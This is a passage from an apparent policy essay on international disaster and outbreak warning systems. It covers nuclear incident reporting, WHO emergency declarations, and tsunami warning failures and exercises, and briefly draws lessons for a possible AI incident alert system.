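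Some of the best evidence then came from Russia itself. On 26 August its weather agency named four radioactive substances it had found after the explosion, including barium-139. Half of any barium-139 decays within 83 minutes, and less than a hundred-thousandth remains after a day, so it must have formed very shortly before the agency detected it. This means that atoms had been splitting in a chain reaction. Russia's nuclear corporation had described the device as an "isotope power source", which suggests a battery heated by radioactive decay. Nils Bøhmer, a Norwegian nuclear safety expert, told The Barents Observer (2019) that such a battery would have produced none of the four substances.

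Outside analysts had already used satellite images and ship movements to argue that the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In October an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering such a missile from the seabed. *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) notes that Russia's representative did not mention the accident in his speech the next day. The American account fits the isotopes, but the United States did not publish the intelligence behind it. The full sequence of events and the reason the stations stopped transmitting are still unclear.

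The IAEA asked Russia about the accident too. Russia replied that the Early Notification Convention did not apply, because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. That reply is hard to reconcile with the convention, which covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located". Russia could have made a better case by arguing that the release was too small to matter abroad. DiNanno himself said the cloud was not dangerous and that the American complaint was about secrecy.

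Nyonoksa exposed a weakness that the ruthenium episode had not, because the stations that went silent in 2019 were in Russia and depended on Russian operators. Most of the laboratories that found ruthenium were outside Russia, so Moscow could deny their conclusions but couldn't switch off their instruments. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), the stations outside Russia with the best chance of detecting the cloud were in Mongolia and northern China, too far away to detect anything that decays within hours.

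### Why earthquakes are easier to check

These disputes don't arise over large earthquakes. The waves pass through the whole planet, so a centre in Hawaii, one in Japan and a university in Europe can each calculate an earthquake's location and magnitude without asking the country where it struck. If their answers differ, they can compare data within minutes. A government that cut off its own seismometers would only make the estimate less precise.

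Sea-level readings are a little more vulnerable, since a vital gauge may fail, as Tonga's did in 2022. Even then, forecasters can use DART stations and other countries' gauges further along the tsunami's path. Having several centres protects against one centre's mistake or one government's silence, but not against an error they all share, such as assuming that only earthquakes cause dangerous tsunamis.

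A country's account of a disease outbreak, by contrast, is very hard to check from outside, because the decisive evidence in the first weeks (patients, samples and medical records) is all inside that country. This is why the argument about sovereignty has been fiercest over health.

### Should inspectors be able to enter without consent?

COVID-19 strengthened the case for giving WHO stronger powers. An international team of scientists convened by WHO did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and did not receive all the raw patient data it asked for. In May 2021 the Independent Panel recommended that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. It also recommended that WHO be able to investigate in any country at short notice, with access to sites and samples and standing visas for its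 experts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another, which has no right to refuse. But no government demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would have been embarrassing and a correct one might have called for a response.

Opponents of inspection argue that laboratories studying dangerous pathogens may hold military or commercial secrets, and that inspectors can be spies. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Opponents also argue that poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin, could expect more visits than rich ones and may doubt that WHO would ever search a laboratory in the United States. Their final objection is that an epidemiologist who arrives against a government's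 wishes still needs local doctors to explain the records, and those doctors may be afraid to talk.

Inspections would also change a government's incentives, though not clearly for the better. In the previous section's calculation, a government was better off reporting an outbreak once outsiders had more than a 50% chance of discovering it, and inspectors could raise that chance. But inspectors have to know where to look, so they help only after somebody suspects something. A government that fears inspection might also have its own doctors look less hard for outbreaks.

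The power to publish seems the better option. It doesn't require anyone to cross a border, it works within hours, and it would have helped in January 2020, when WHO repeated Chinese assurances it could not check. The main risk is that WHO could seriously damage a country's trade by publishing a false rumour. The existing duty to consult the country first is a reasonable protection, as long as the country can't use it to delay publication indefinitely.

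In January 2022 the United States proposed going further, in amendments to the IHR that WHO (2022) circulated to all the parties. The proposal would have removed WHO's duty to consult a country before acting on unofficial reports. A country that had not accepted WHO's help within 48 hours would have counted as refusing it, and WHO would then have had to share what it knew if the risk was serious enough. The amendments that governments adopted in 2024 keep the duty to consult, set no 48-hour limit and give inspectors no right of entry. The main gain for advocates of stronger powers in this part of the rules was the change from "may" to "should".

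### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

The World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. It deals mainly with preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines, and gives WHO no power to inspect. Under its sovereignty clause, nothing in it lets WHO's staff, including the Director-General, direct or change a country's laws or policies. The clause explicitly rules out WHO ordering a country to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose a lockdown, the measures that critics feared most. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. It takes effect after 60 ratifications.

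The IHR already contained a milder clause. Article 3 recognises each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws, and adds that these laws should uphold the purpose of the IHR. The IHR also define WHO's emergency recommendations as "non-binding advice".

Despite these assurances, the United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Its claim that WHO could order lockdowns misreads the text, but its other concerns are harder to dismiss. WHO's advice can put political pressure on a government even if it has no legal force. The US health department also complained that the amendments did too little about China's influence over WHO during outbreaks. But WHO would need more authority over its members to stand up to China, and the United States was refusing to accept more.

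WHO counted 182 parties bound by the amended rules. That number may have risen, because the four countries that had rejected an earlier set of amendments had until March 2026 to decide on the new ones. The new amendments would then apply to them from 19 September 2026.

The American withdrawal from WHO in January 2026 matters more for verification than the rejection did. If an unexplained illness appeared in Texas, WHO could still learn of it from the news and ask about it, but the US government no longer considers itself obliged to answer within 24 hours. American journalists, state health departments and university laboratories would probably make a cover-up difficult. The United States may lose more as a recipient of information, because WHO sends its confidential early information to the parties to the IHR, and a country that says it is no longer a party can't count on receiving it.

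## Who decides to raise the alarm?

Once officials know that a danger is real, who decides whether to raise the alarm depends on the type of danger. For disease, WHO's Director-General alone decides. For tsunamis in the Pacific, each government decides for its own coast, using forecasts from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC). After a nuclear accident, the country where it happened rates its severity.

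### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. An outbreak can meet this definition before it crosses a border.

Article 12 sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the article with the latest amendments. A Director-General who believes that a PHEIC is under way must consult the country concerned. If the country agrees, the Director-General asks an emergency committee of outside experts which measures to recommend. If the Director-General and the country have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The country can put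 its case to the committee but has no veto.

The Director-General must consider the country's information, the Annex 2 flowchart, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread, and disruption to travel and trade. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. In the resolution in *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly asks WHO to develop a risk assessment approach to guide the decision, so governments may have found the criteria too loose.

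The WHO Director-General alone decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). In July 2022, nine members of the emergency committee on mpox opposed a declaration and six favoured it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing.

A declaration has little legal effect. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. Countries may ignore these recommendations, which expire after three months unless WHO renews them. Under the amended rules, WHO must also help countries obtain vaccines, tests and medicines. A declaration doesn't release a fixed sum of money. It mainly serves to persuade governments and donors that an outbreak needs their attention now.

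### Ebola in 2014

The largest Ebola epidemic on record began in Guinea in December 2013. Laboratories identified the virus in March 2014, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. The virus had reached Liberia within days and Sierra Leone by late May. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a PHEIC on 8 August, by which time four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

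In May 2015, a panel of outside experts reviewing WHO's Ebola response said it was still unclear why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to adequate action, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). Two months later, the final report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) gave several reasons. Surveillance was poor, families hid cases, and few people expected the outbreak to grow because earlier ones had been small. Experienced WHO staff sent warnings from the field and headquarters, but either these never reached the organisation's leaders or the leaders didn't see how serious they were.

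Politics also played a part. Some national authorities at first denied having cases, and WHO was reluctant to challenge them or damage their economies. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 show that staff raised the possibility of a declaration two months before Chan made one. The panel also lists the criticism WHO received for declaring a PHEIC over influenza in 2009. It concludes that "independent and courageous decision-making" was absent in the early months.

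WHO could send people and money to West Africa without declaring a PHEIC. But according to the panel, it activated its own emergency procedures late because of its judgments about the declaration. In effect, a step meant to alert other countries had also become a condition for WHO's own response.

An earlier declaration would probably have saved lives, but it is hard to say how many. The UN set up its Ebola mission only in September, weeks after the declaration. Many countries also imposed travel and trade restrictions against WHO's advice, which hindered the delivery of staff and supplies. WHO's fear of harming the affected countries was therefore reasonable, though it led to the wrong decision. The panel wanted governments to consider sanctions for such restrictions, but Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) called this unlikely to win support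 from the countries that had imposed the restrictions.

WHO's later record with Ebola is mixed. During an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that began in August 2018, the emergency committee advised against a PHEIC three times before supporting one in July 2019. For a 2026 outbreak in the same country, WHO declared a PHEIC one day after scientists identified the virus.

### One alarm or several levels?

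The Ebola panel called the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern "a single binary decision" and suggested an intermediate level that would alert other countries sooner. Its chair, Barbara Stocking, told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that waiting for the full declaration meant acting too late. Joanne Liu, president of Médecins Sans Frontières, agreed. Patel and George name the all-or-nothing alarm as one of three flaws in the International Health Regulations that they link to the slow declaration over COVID-19. An intermediate level might have helped the COVID-19 committee, which split evenly in January 2020 over whether to declare an emergency.

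However, WHO had already tried graded alerts for influenza, and they caused problems. In 2009 it used a scale of six phases based on how far a new virus had spread. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in at least two of WHO's regions, regardless of how ill people became. WHO moved to phase 6 that June for a virus that was mild in most patients. Some governments had contracts or plans that committed them to buying vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. The phase was correct by WHO's definition, but people mistook it for a measure of severity. WHO dropped the six phases in 2013.

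A cautious committee might also settle for a middle level when the evidence already supports a full alarm. A middle level would help most if each level committed governments or WHO to particular actions, such as releasing emergency funds or sending experts. Without such commitments, the committee would have one more decision to argue about.

WHO referred the panel's idea to a review committee in 2015. *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies?* (Ravelo, 2020) reported that many governments wanted graded alerts. But Lothar Wieler, chair of a new review committee, said the case for an intermediate level still needed examination. Governments considered an "early action alert" below the PHEIC while negotiating the 2024 amendments, then dropped it.

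They added a level at the top instead. A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds what those countries' health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
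- it needs rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action by whole governments and societies

The words "at high risk" allow the Director-General to act before hospitals fill up. But the new category can't make the first alarm earlier, because the Director-General must determine that there is a PHEIC before deciding whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Under the IHR, a pandemic emergency adds few duties to those of an ordinary PHEIC. It would matter more once the Pandemic Agreement is in force, because participating manufacturers would then aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing for the disease.

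### Why the PTWC stopped issuing warnings to other countries

Until October 2014 the PTWC placed countries under a tsunami "watch" or "warning". A government could reach a different conclusion from the same data, which left its people with two official answers. Aliaga, Yamamoto and Mosquera (2010), in *27 February 2010 Chile Earthquake and Tsunami Event*, recorded several such conflicts after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Chile. About an hour after the earthquake, Colombia's tsunami centre said the country's coast was not in danger. Eight minutes later the PTWC placed Colombia under a watch, and three hours after that under a warning covering the whole Pacific. The Colombian centre was still sending messages "to clarify confusion" that night. Ecuador cancelled its own warning nearly eight hours before the PTWC lifted the warning for most of the ocean.

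UNESCO/IOC's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) cites this kind of confusion as one reason the PTWC dropped the terms "watch" and "warning" for other countries. Each country is sovereign and responsible for its own people's safety, so each should set its own level of alert. The guide also acknowledges that the old rules produced too many warnings, since most places under a warning never had a destructive wave. Member countries had asked for the change, according to McCreery's *Changes to the Tsunami Threat Message* (2014). The PTWC still issues watches and warnings for American coasts.

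The first message still depends mostly on the earthquake's magnitude. For a shallow earthquake under the sea, the 2014 guide sets these thresholds:

| Magnitude | What the PTWC's first message says |
|---|---|
| 6.5–7.0 | No tsunami threat, though the sea level may change slightly |
| 7.1–7.5 | Possible threat to coasts within 300 km |
| 7.6–7.8 | Possible threat to coasts within 1,000 km |
| 7.9 or more | Possible threat to coasts that a tsunami could reach within three hours |

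Later messages forecast wave heights above the tide in four bands: under 0.3 m, 0.3 to 1 m, 1 to 3 m, and over 3 m. A government that expects half a metre may only need to clear its beaches and harbours, while one that expects four metres can evacuate whole districts. The PTWC publishes the text but sends the detailed maps only to national contact points, because the public might misread them. It also stopped issuing cancellations (New Zealand Ministry of Civil Defence & Emergency Management, 2014). It now sends a final message, and each country decides when people can go home.

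A similar division of work could make an AI alert system easier for governments to accept. A central body could describe how a dangerous model might spread and what harm it could do, and leave each government to decide whether to disconnect systems or block a service. But this works only if governments can act on the information they receive, which Chile failed to do in 2010.

### Chile cancels its alert

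The times below are local and come from Aliaga and colleagues and from a 2022 court judgment, *Figueroa/Fisco de Chile* (30º Juzgado Civil de Santiago). The state's lawyers supplied the times of the cancellation and the later waves, and some of those times are approximate.

| Time on 27 February 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:34 | Earthquake off central Chile |
| 03:46 | The PTWC issues a warning for Chile and Peru |
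| 03:51 | The navy's oceanographic service radios a tsunami alert to the national emergency office |
| 04:07 | The service sends the alert by fax |
| 04:25 | The first wave hits Robinson Crusoe Island, more than 670 km offshore |
| 05:10 | The service cancels the alert |
| 05:20–06:40 | More waves hit Valparaíso, Constitución and Talcahuano |

The emergency office never passed the alert on to the public. According to Americas Quarterly, this was partly because the office and the navy used different terms. The office used "yellow alert" for a precaution and "red alert" for imminent danger. The navy could issue a "tsunami alert" or a "tsunami alarm", and either should have led to an evacuation. Patricio Rosende, a senior interior ministry official, took the faxed "tsunami alert" for a yellow alert. About an hour after the earthquake, he went on national television and ruled out a tsunami.

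The navy's service also tried to alert ports and ships directly, but its message reached only 8 of 70 recipients, and it took two or three days to find this out. The state argued that the earthquake had cut off Robinson Crusoe Island. The court rejected this because telephone records showed eight calls to or from the island's police post between 03:52 and 04:21. Nobody had used that line to pass on the alert. When an alert did reach the island two weeks later, the inhabitants got to high ground in five minutes. The court concluded that the victims could have escaped in the 18 minutes between the fax and the first wave.

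Cancelling the alert was a separate mistake. The navy's service told Aliaga and colleagues that it had seen no significant change at the sea-level gauges it was monitoring, including those at Talcahuano and San Antonio. But the state's own lawyers said the disaster had disabled both of those gauges. If so, the navy may have treated missing readings as evidence that there was no wave. After officials lifted the alert, people went back to their homes on the coast, according to The Tico Times' *Lessons from 2010 Chile earthquake saved lives this week, say experts* (2015). According to Aliaga and colleagues, the tsunami killed more than 156 people in Chile.

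The court found both agencies at fault. In a separate case, a criminal court convicted the emergency office's shift chief of negligent homicide. AFP's *Chile ordered to pay $2.7 mn to 2010 tsunami victims* (2016) describes another judgment, in favour of 20 victims' families. When a magnitude 8.3 earthquake struck in September 2015, the government quickly evacuated about a million people, and far fewer died than in 2010. Chile had invested in warnings and sturdier buildings since 2010. Its officials had also seen colleagues stand trial over the failure to warn people, which presumably made them more willing to risk a false alarm.

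### Fukushima's rising rating

The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The country where an event happens chooses its rating, and the IAEA circulates it. Ratings run from 0 (no safety significance) to 7 (a major accident). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The rating depends on how much radiation reached people and the environment, how badly the barriers inside the plant failed, and how many safety measures stopped working.

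Japan's nuclear regulator initially rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant level 3. It raised the rating to level 4 on 12 March 2011, a day after the earthquake, then to level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. France's nuclear regulator had publicly rated the accident level 6 by 15 March. Level 7 begins at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131. In April, Japanese agencies estimated the release at 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels, far above that threshold but about a tenth of Chernobyl's. Both accidents are rated level 7 because the scale goes no higher.

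Most of the radioactive material had escaped before the regulator chose level 7, but the government hadn't waited for the rating. On the evening of 11 March, it ordered people within 3 km of the plant to leave, and it extended the zone to 20 km a day later. The IAEA intends INES for explaining events to the public, not for deciding how to protect people. But a low early rating can do harm if other governments take it as a forecast. A severity scale for AI incidents would have the same weakness, since nobody knows the full damage on the first day.

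### What do false alarms cost?

On 7 May 1986 an earthquake of about magnitude 8 struck off the Aleutian Islands, and Hawaii evacuated its coast. The waves that arrived were only about half a metre high, and the evacuation cost the state some $30 million in lost working time. About three quarters of Hawaii's tsunami warnings in the second half of the twentieth century proved unnecessary.

That sounds like a poor record, but a missed tsunami can cost much more than an evacuation. If *p* is the probability of a destructive tsunami, *L* the loss that an evacuation would prevent and *C* the cost of evacuating, officials should evacuate when

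p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose that an evacuation costs $30 million and would prevent $2 billion in losses if disaster struck, including a monetary value for deaths. Officials should order an evacuation if the probability of disaster is above 1.5%. If every false alarm also did $70 million of damage by making people less willing to leave next time, the threshold would rise to about 5%. Even so, 19 out of 20 evacuations ordered at that threshold would be unnecessary.

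Countries faced this trade-off on 30 July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. The tsunami flooded the Russian port of Severo-Kurilsk, but waves on most distant coasts were modest. Japan urged nearly two million people to leave and measured waves of little more than a metre. One woman there died when her car went off a cliff while she was evacuating. Chile evacuated about 1.4 million people. Mexico cancelled its warning that evening after checking sea levels along its coast, while Chile kept its alert for longer, according to IntelliNews' *Chile lifts tsunami alert after Russian earthquake sparks mass evacuation*. Chile's caution is understandable after 2010. The evacuations suggest that many people will still leave after years of alarms in which little happened, though they don't show how many stayed behind because of those alarms.

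Studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In 1996, two hurricanes led to evacuation orders in South Carolina but came ashore elsewhere. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a survey of residents, found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second hurricane. By contrast, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they were bad at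 estimating how common false alarms were.

The difference may be due to how often people are warned. Some Americans hear several tornado warnings a year, whereas an evacuation order for a hurricane or tsunami is rare and people can often learn why the danger passed. The tornado results are the better guide for a system that will send many alerts, as one for AI incidents might. False alarms probably reduce compliance where they are common, but the evidence doesn't justify holding back a warning about a rare and deadly event.

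Accusations of a false alarm can also make officials slower to issue the next warning. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' links to drug companies. A review under the IHR found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but later estimates put the first year's toll at around 280,000, so the alarm was not clearly false. The criticism still became one of WHO's reasons for waiting when Ebola spread in 2014.

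## Do warnings reach people who can act?

A correct warning still fails if people in danger don't receive it or don't know what to do. In 2004, scientists in Hawaii took only minutes to detect the earthquake that caused the deadliest tsunami on record, but they had almost no one to call in the countries it was about to hit. Indonesia had its own warning centre by 2018, but when a tsunami struck the city of Palu that year, the centre's warning reached few people on the shore.

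### The Indian Ocean, 2004

The earthquake struck off northern Sumatra at 2:59 p.m. on Christmas Day, Hawaii time, according to an early NOAA log. The table is based on a fuller log that NOAA (2004) compiled using phone records, and gives times in hours and minutes after the earthquake. NOAA was still verifying some of the times, including when the waves arrived.

| Time after the earthquake | Event |
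|---|---|
| 0:08 | Seismic signals set off an alarm at the PTWC in Hawaii |
| 0:15 | The PTWC tells Pacific countries that their coasts face no tsunami threat |
| 0:16 | Waves begin to hit northern Sumatra and the Nicobar Islands |
| 1:05 | A second bulletin raises the magnitude to 8.5 and mentions a possible tsunami near the epicentre |
| 1:31 | The PTWC phones Australia's weather bureau, finds the line busy and calls the country's emergency agency instead |
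| 1:46 | Waves begin to hit Sri Lanka, India and Thailand |
| 3:31 | Waves begin to hit the Maldives |
| 4:13 | Reuters reports that a tsunami has struck Sri Lanka |
| 4:26 | The PTWC gets its first sea-level reading from the Indian Ocean, 0.5 m at Cocos Island |
| 7:01 | The US State Department calls the PTWC and offers to contact embassies |
| 7:16 | The PTWC briefs the US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius. The waves have already passed Mauritius |

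For the first hour, the scientists on duty at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC) did not know how large the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was. They and several other observatories initially estimated its magnitude at about 8.0. The next day, Harvard University's seismologists put it at 9.0, which meant it had released about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.0 earthquake. The PTWC also had no buoys in the Indian Ocean and could get data from only one gauge there, at Cocos Island. The gauge's reading arrived two hours and 40 minutes after the waves had reached Sri Lanka. The staff learned of the destructive tsunami from a news story.

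After issuing their first bulletin on the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, staff at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center made the phone calls their procedures required. They called Hawaii's civil defence agency, two US military commands and the International Tsunami Information Center, none of which could evacuate a beach in Sri Lanka. According to *Extreme Waves* (Smith, 2006), the center tried to reach Indonesia and other countries in the tsunami's path but had no established system for doing so. NOAA's log doesn't list a call to Indonesia.

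The second bulletin went out 41 minutes before the waves reached Sri Lanka. But it mentioned a danger only near the epicentre, so even a Sri Lankan official who read it, some 1,600 km away, would have had little reason to order an evacuation.

The Maldives are the clearest case of a failure to communicate. The tsunami arrived there an hour and three quarters after it hit Sri Lanka. By then, huge numbers of people had seen it and many had died, so the danger was clear even without seismic data. But no office in one country was responsible for warning the next, and about 100 people died in the Maldives.

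*The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*, a history by Senesac and Romano published by the US National Weather Service, credits the PTWC and the State Department with alerting East Africa "well in advance" and possibly saving thousands of lives. The log only partly supports this. When the conference call with the embassies began, waves were close to Madagascar and had started to reach the northernmost part of Africa's east coast. Places further south may have gained some time.

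About six hours after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, a Sri Lankan naval commander phoned the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center to ask whether aftershocks could cause more waves. The US ambassador in Sri Lanka called a quarter of an hour later to arrange a contact point for future warnings. Setting one up before the earthquake would have cost almost nothing. NOAA notes that people had raised the need for warnings outside the Pacific since 1985, with little result. After the tsunami killed about 228,000 people, governments set up a warning system for the Indian Ocean.

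### Palu, 2018

On 28 September 2018, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck the Indonesian island of Sulawesi at 18:02 local time. Indonesia's weather and earthquake agency issued a tsunami warning five minutes later, about as fast as any centre could. But the city of Palu lies at the head of a long, narrow bay, and the earthquake caused landslides along its shores. The first waves reached parts of the bay within a few minutes, before or just after the warning went out.

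The warning then had to travel over networks the earthquake had just wrecked. Power failed, phone masts went down and the city's sirens stayed silent. Hundreds of people had gathered on the beach for a festival. The agency ended its warning about half an hour later, after a gauge some 200 km away showed the water rising only six centimetres. By then the waves had struck, so the cancellation probably did less harm than Chile's in 2010, but it shows the agency did not know what was happening in Palu.

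The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Exercise Pacific Wave 24*, a draft report on a tsunami exercise, gives the death toll as 4,340. Many of the victims died in collapsed buildings or in neighbourhoods where the shaking turned the ground to liquid mud, and a tsunami warning could not have saved them.

Better phone networks would have helped only a little, because the waves left almost no time for a message. People close to the source have to treat the earthquake itself as the warning. On Simeulue, an Indonesian island near the epicentre of the 2004 earthquake, families had passed down the story of a 1907 tsunami. When the ground shook, people ran uphill, and only seven of roughly 78,000 inhabitants died. The commission estimates that local and regional tsunamis have caused 99% of tsunami casualties in the Pacific, so public education may well save more lives there than a faster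 bulletin from Hawaii.

### Tsunami exercises

Pacific countries have held joint tsunami exercises, called Pacific Wave, roughly every two years since 2006. The eleventh ran from September to November 2024. More than 40 countries belong to the region's warning system, but only 11 countries and territories reported on the communications test, and 20 evaluated their own national exercises.

The test messages mostly arrived by email within two minutes. Fax, one of the backups, was less reliable. One of Hong Kong's fax lines could not receive messages from China's tsunami centre, and French Polynesia had received no faxes from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center since 2021 because of a problem at its telephone company. A fault like this can go unnoticed for years, until email fails and the backup is needed.

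The weaknesses were greater further down the chain:

- 17 of the 20 countries and territories had a tsunami response plan, but only 11 had one for waves that arrive within an hour
- seven had a national plan for evacuating the coast
- five had evacuation maps, signs and assembly points for every community at risk
- some countries had left their disaster management offices out of the exercise altogether

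These 20 include Japan, Chile and New Zealand, which have long experience of tsunamis. The countries that sent no evaluation are probably less prepared on average.

The United States has found similar problems at home. Cal Poly Humboldt (2025) reports that in two tsunami warnings there, in December 2024 and July 2025, the instruments and analysis worked well, but there were failures in communication, in how officials described the threat and in how people responded. TsuInfo Alert's *2026 National Tsunami Hazard Mitigation Program Annual Meeting* (2026) describes a three-year review of American tsunami alerts that state and federal agencies completed in March 2026. The reviewers called for standard procedures for sounding sirens, a way to sound them remotely, and more training for the duty officers who decide on alerts. They also wanted forecasters to explain or drop the phrase "danger still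 being evaluated".

In May 2026, 2,677 people from 49 agencies practised for an earthquake off Washington and Oregon. Some found the forecast times confusing, partly because the messages treated the earthquake as a single point when the fault would rupture along hundreds of miles. An exercise can easily reveal such misunderstandings, since the forecasters know what they meant and can ask people what they understood.

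The planners of the 2026 Pacific Wave exercise wanted harder tests. *Exercise Pacific Wave 2026* (Kong, 2026) lists options such as a night shift with few staff, the loss of an international warning centre, or a tsunami not caused by an earthquake. The planners also encouraged countries to practise using radio. Australia held its part of the exercise on 26 August (Bureau of Meteorology, *Annual tsunami warning testing*, 2026).

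### Unconfirmed messages at the IAEA

The IAEA tests its nuclear arrangements with Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, at three levels. The simplest checks whether messages get through, and the most demanding simulates a whole emergency. The largest recent exercise, in June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

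In the small tests, the IAEA found that only 42% of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51% the year before. Some officials may have read the message without replying. But the sender can't tell whether anyone read an unanswered message, and in a real emergency would have to spend time finding out. Chile's navy had the same problem in 2010.

High participation in the IAEA's big exercises doesn't show that contact points work at any hour, because the IAEA shares its schedule in advance so that more countries can join. An official who has prepared for months will be at the desk when the simulation starts. A short, unannounced message at three in the morning would be a better test.

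### Did health scores predict performance in COVID-19?

Under the International Health Regulations, countries report to WHO every year on their own ability to detect and respond to health emergencies. Since 2016 they have also been able to invite outside experts to carry out a Joint External Evaluation, which scores them from 1 to 5 in areas such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency planning. The Global Health Security Index, which two American institutions and a research company published in October 2019, used some of the same evidence to rank 195 countries.

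Within months, COVID-19 tested that ranking. The United States had ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both had very high death tolls for rich countries. New Zealand had ranked 35th and had fewer than 100 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. The Independent Panel concluded that none of the main measures of preparedness had predicted how well countries would do.

Statistical studies are more divided on whether preparedness scores predicted how countries fared against COVID-19. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between these scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for the age of each population and for uncounted deaths, and found that countries with higher scores on the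 index tended to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States was a glaring exception.

High scores therefore probably reflect something useful, especially in poorer countries that lack laboratories and trained staff. But an evaluator can count laboratories much more easily than predict whether a president will act on their findings, so the scores could not show which governments would fail to use February 2020 to prepare after WHO had raised the alarm.

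### Sensors, staff and money

A warning system that worked in its last exercise can decay before the next disaster. Nine seismic stations in Alaska, mostly in the Aleutian Islands, help American forecasters judge earthquakes on one of the world's most active faults. They cost about $300,000 a year. Bush, in *U.S. tsunami warning system, reeling from funding and staffing cuts*, reports that federal funding lapsed in 2024, that the University of Alaska Fairbanks paid for another year, and that the Trump administration then declined to renew the grant. The operators first planned to abandon the stations in November 2025. By December they expected to lose them in January 2026, according to OPB's *Nine Alaska seismic stations to go dark in January* (2025).

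NOAA's spokeswoman said the warning centres could still do their job without the stations' data because they have other sources. Michael West, who directs the Alaska Earthquake Center, replied in effect that there are no other instruments nearby. The grant also paid for a direct feed from the center's other sensors to the warning centres. In a letter of 19 November, the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) urged NOAA to restore the data. The warning centres would still detect a large Alaskan earthquake without these stations, but they might take longer to describe it or do so less precisely. Washington State's tsunami specialist expected more doubt about wave heights, which could lead to unnecessary evacuations. Hawaii's needless evacuation in 1986 cost about 100 times the stations' annual cost.

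In autumn 2025 the tsunami warning centre in Alaska had filled only 11 of its 20 full-time posts, and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had filled 12 of 16. Federal grants to help states prepare for tsunamis had fallen from the usual $6 million to $4 million. By May 2026 the Alaskan centre was training three new duty scientists, and the National Weather Service was bringing both centres under one office, which could fix an old weakness. The two centres used different hardware and software, so neither could fully take over if the other failed (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2025).

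The deep-ocean DART stations need constant maintenance too, since storms and salt water damage the buoys. The American network grew from six stations in 2001 to 39 in 2008. Five years later a third of them were "dead", according to *Outages Spread in Critical Tsunami Warning System* (2013), a press release from PEER, a group that represents public employees. In March 2021 a water pipe broke at NOAA's headquarters in Maryland and knocked out the servers, which cut off both warning centres from the DART data. According to a news report reproduced in PEER's *NOAA's tsunami sensors went down*, managers told staff not to discuss the outage on social media.

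Other Pacific countries rely on a US centre whose budget Congress and the White House decide. Japan and China run regional centres that could cover part of the gap if its bulletins stopped. A country that relies on a single foreign centre ought to know what it would do in that case, which is one reason to rehearse it.

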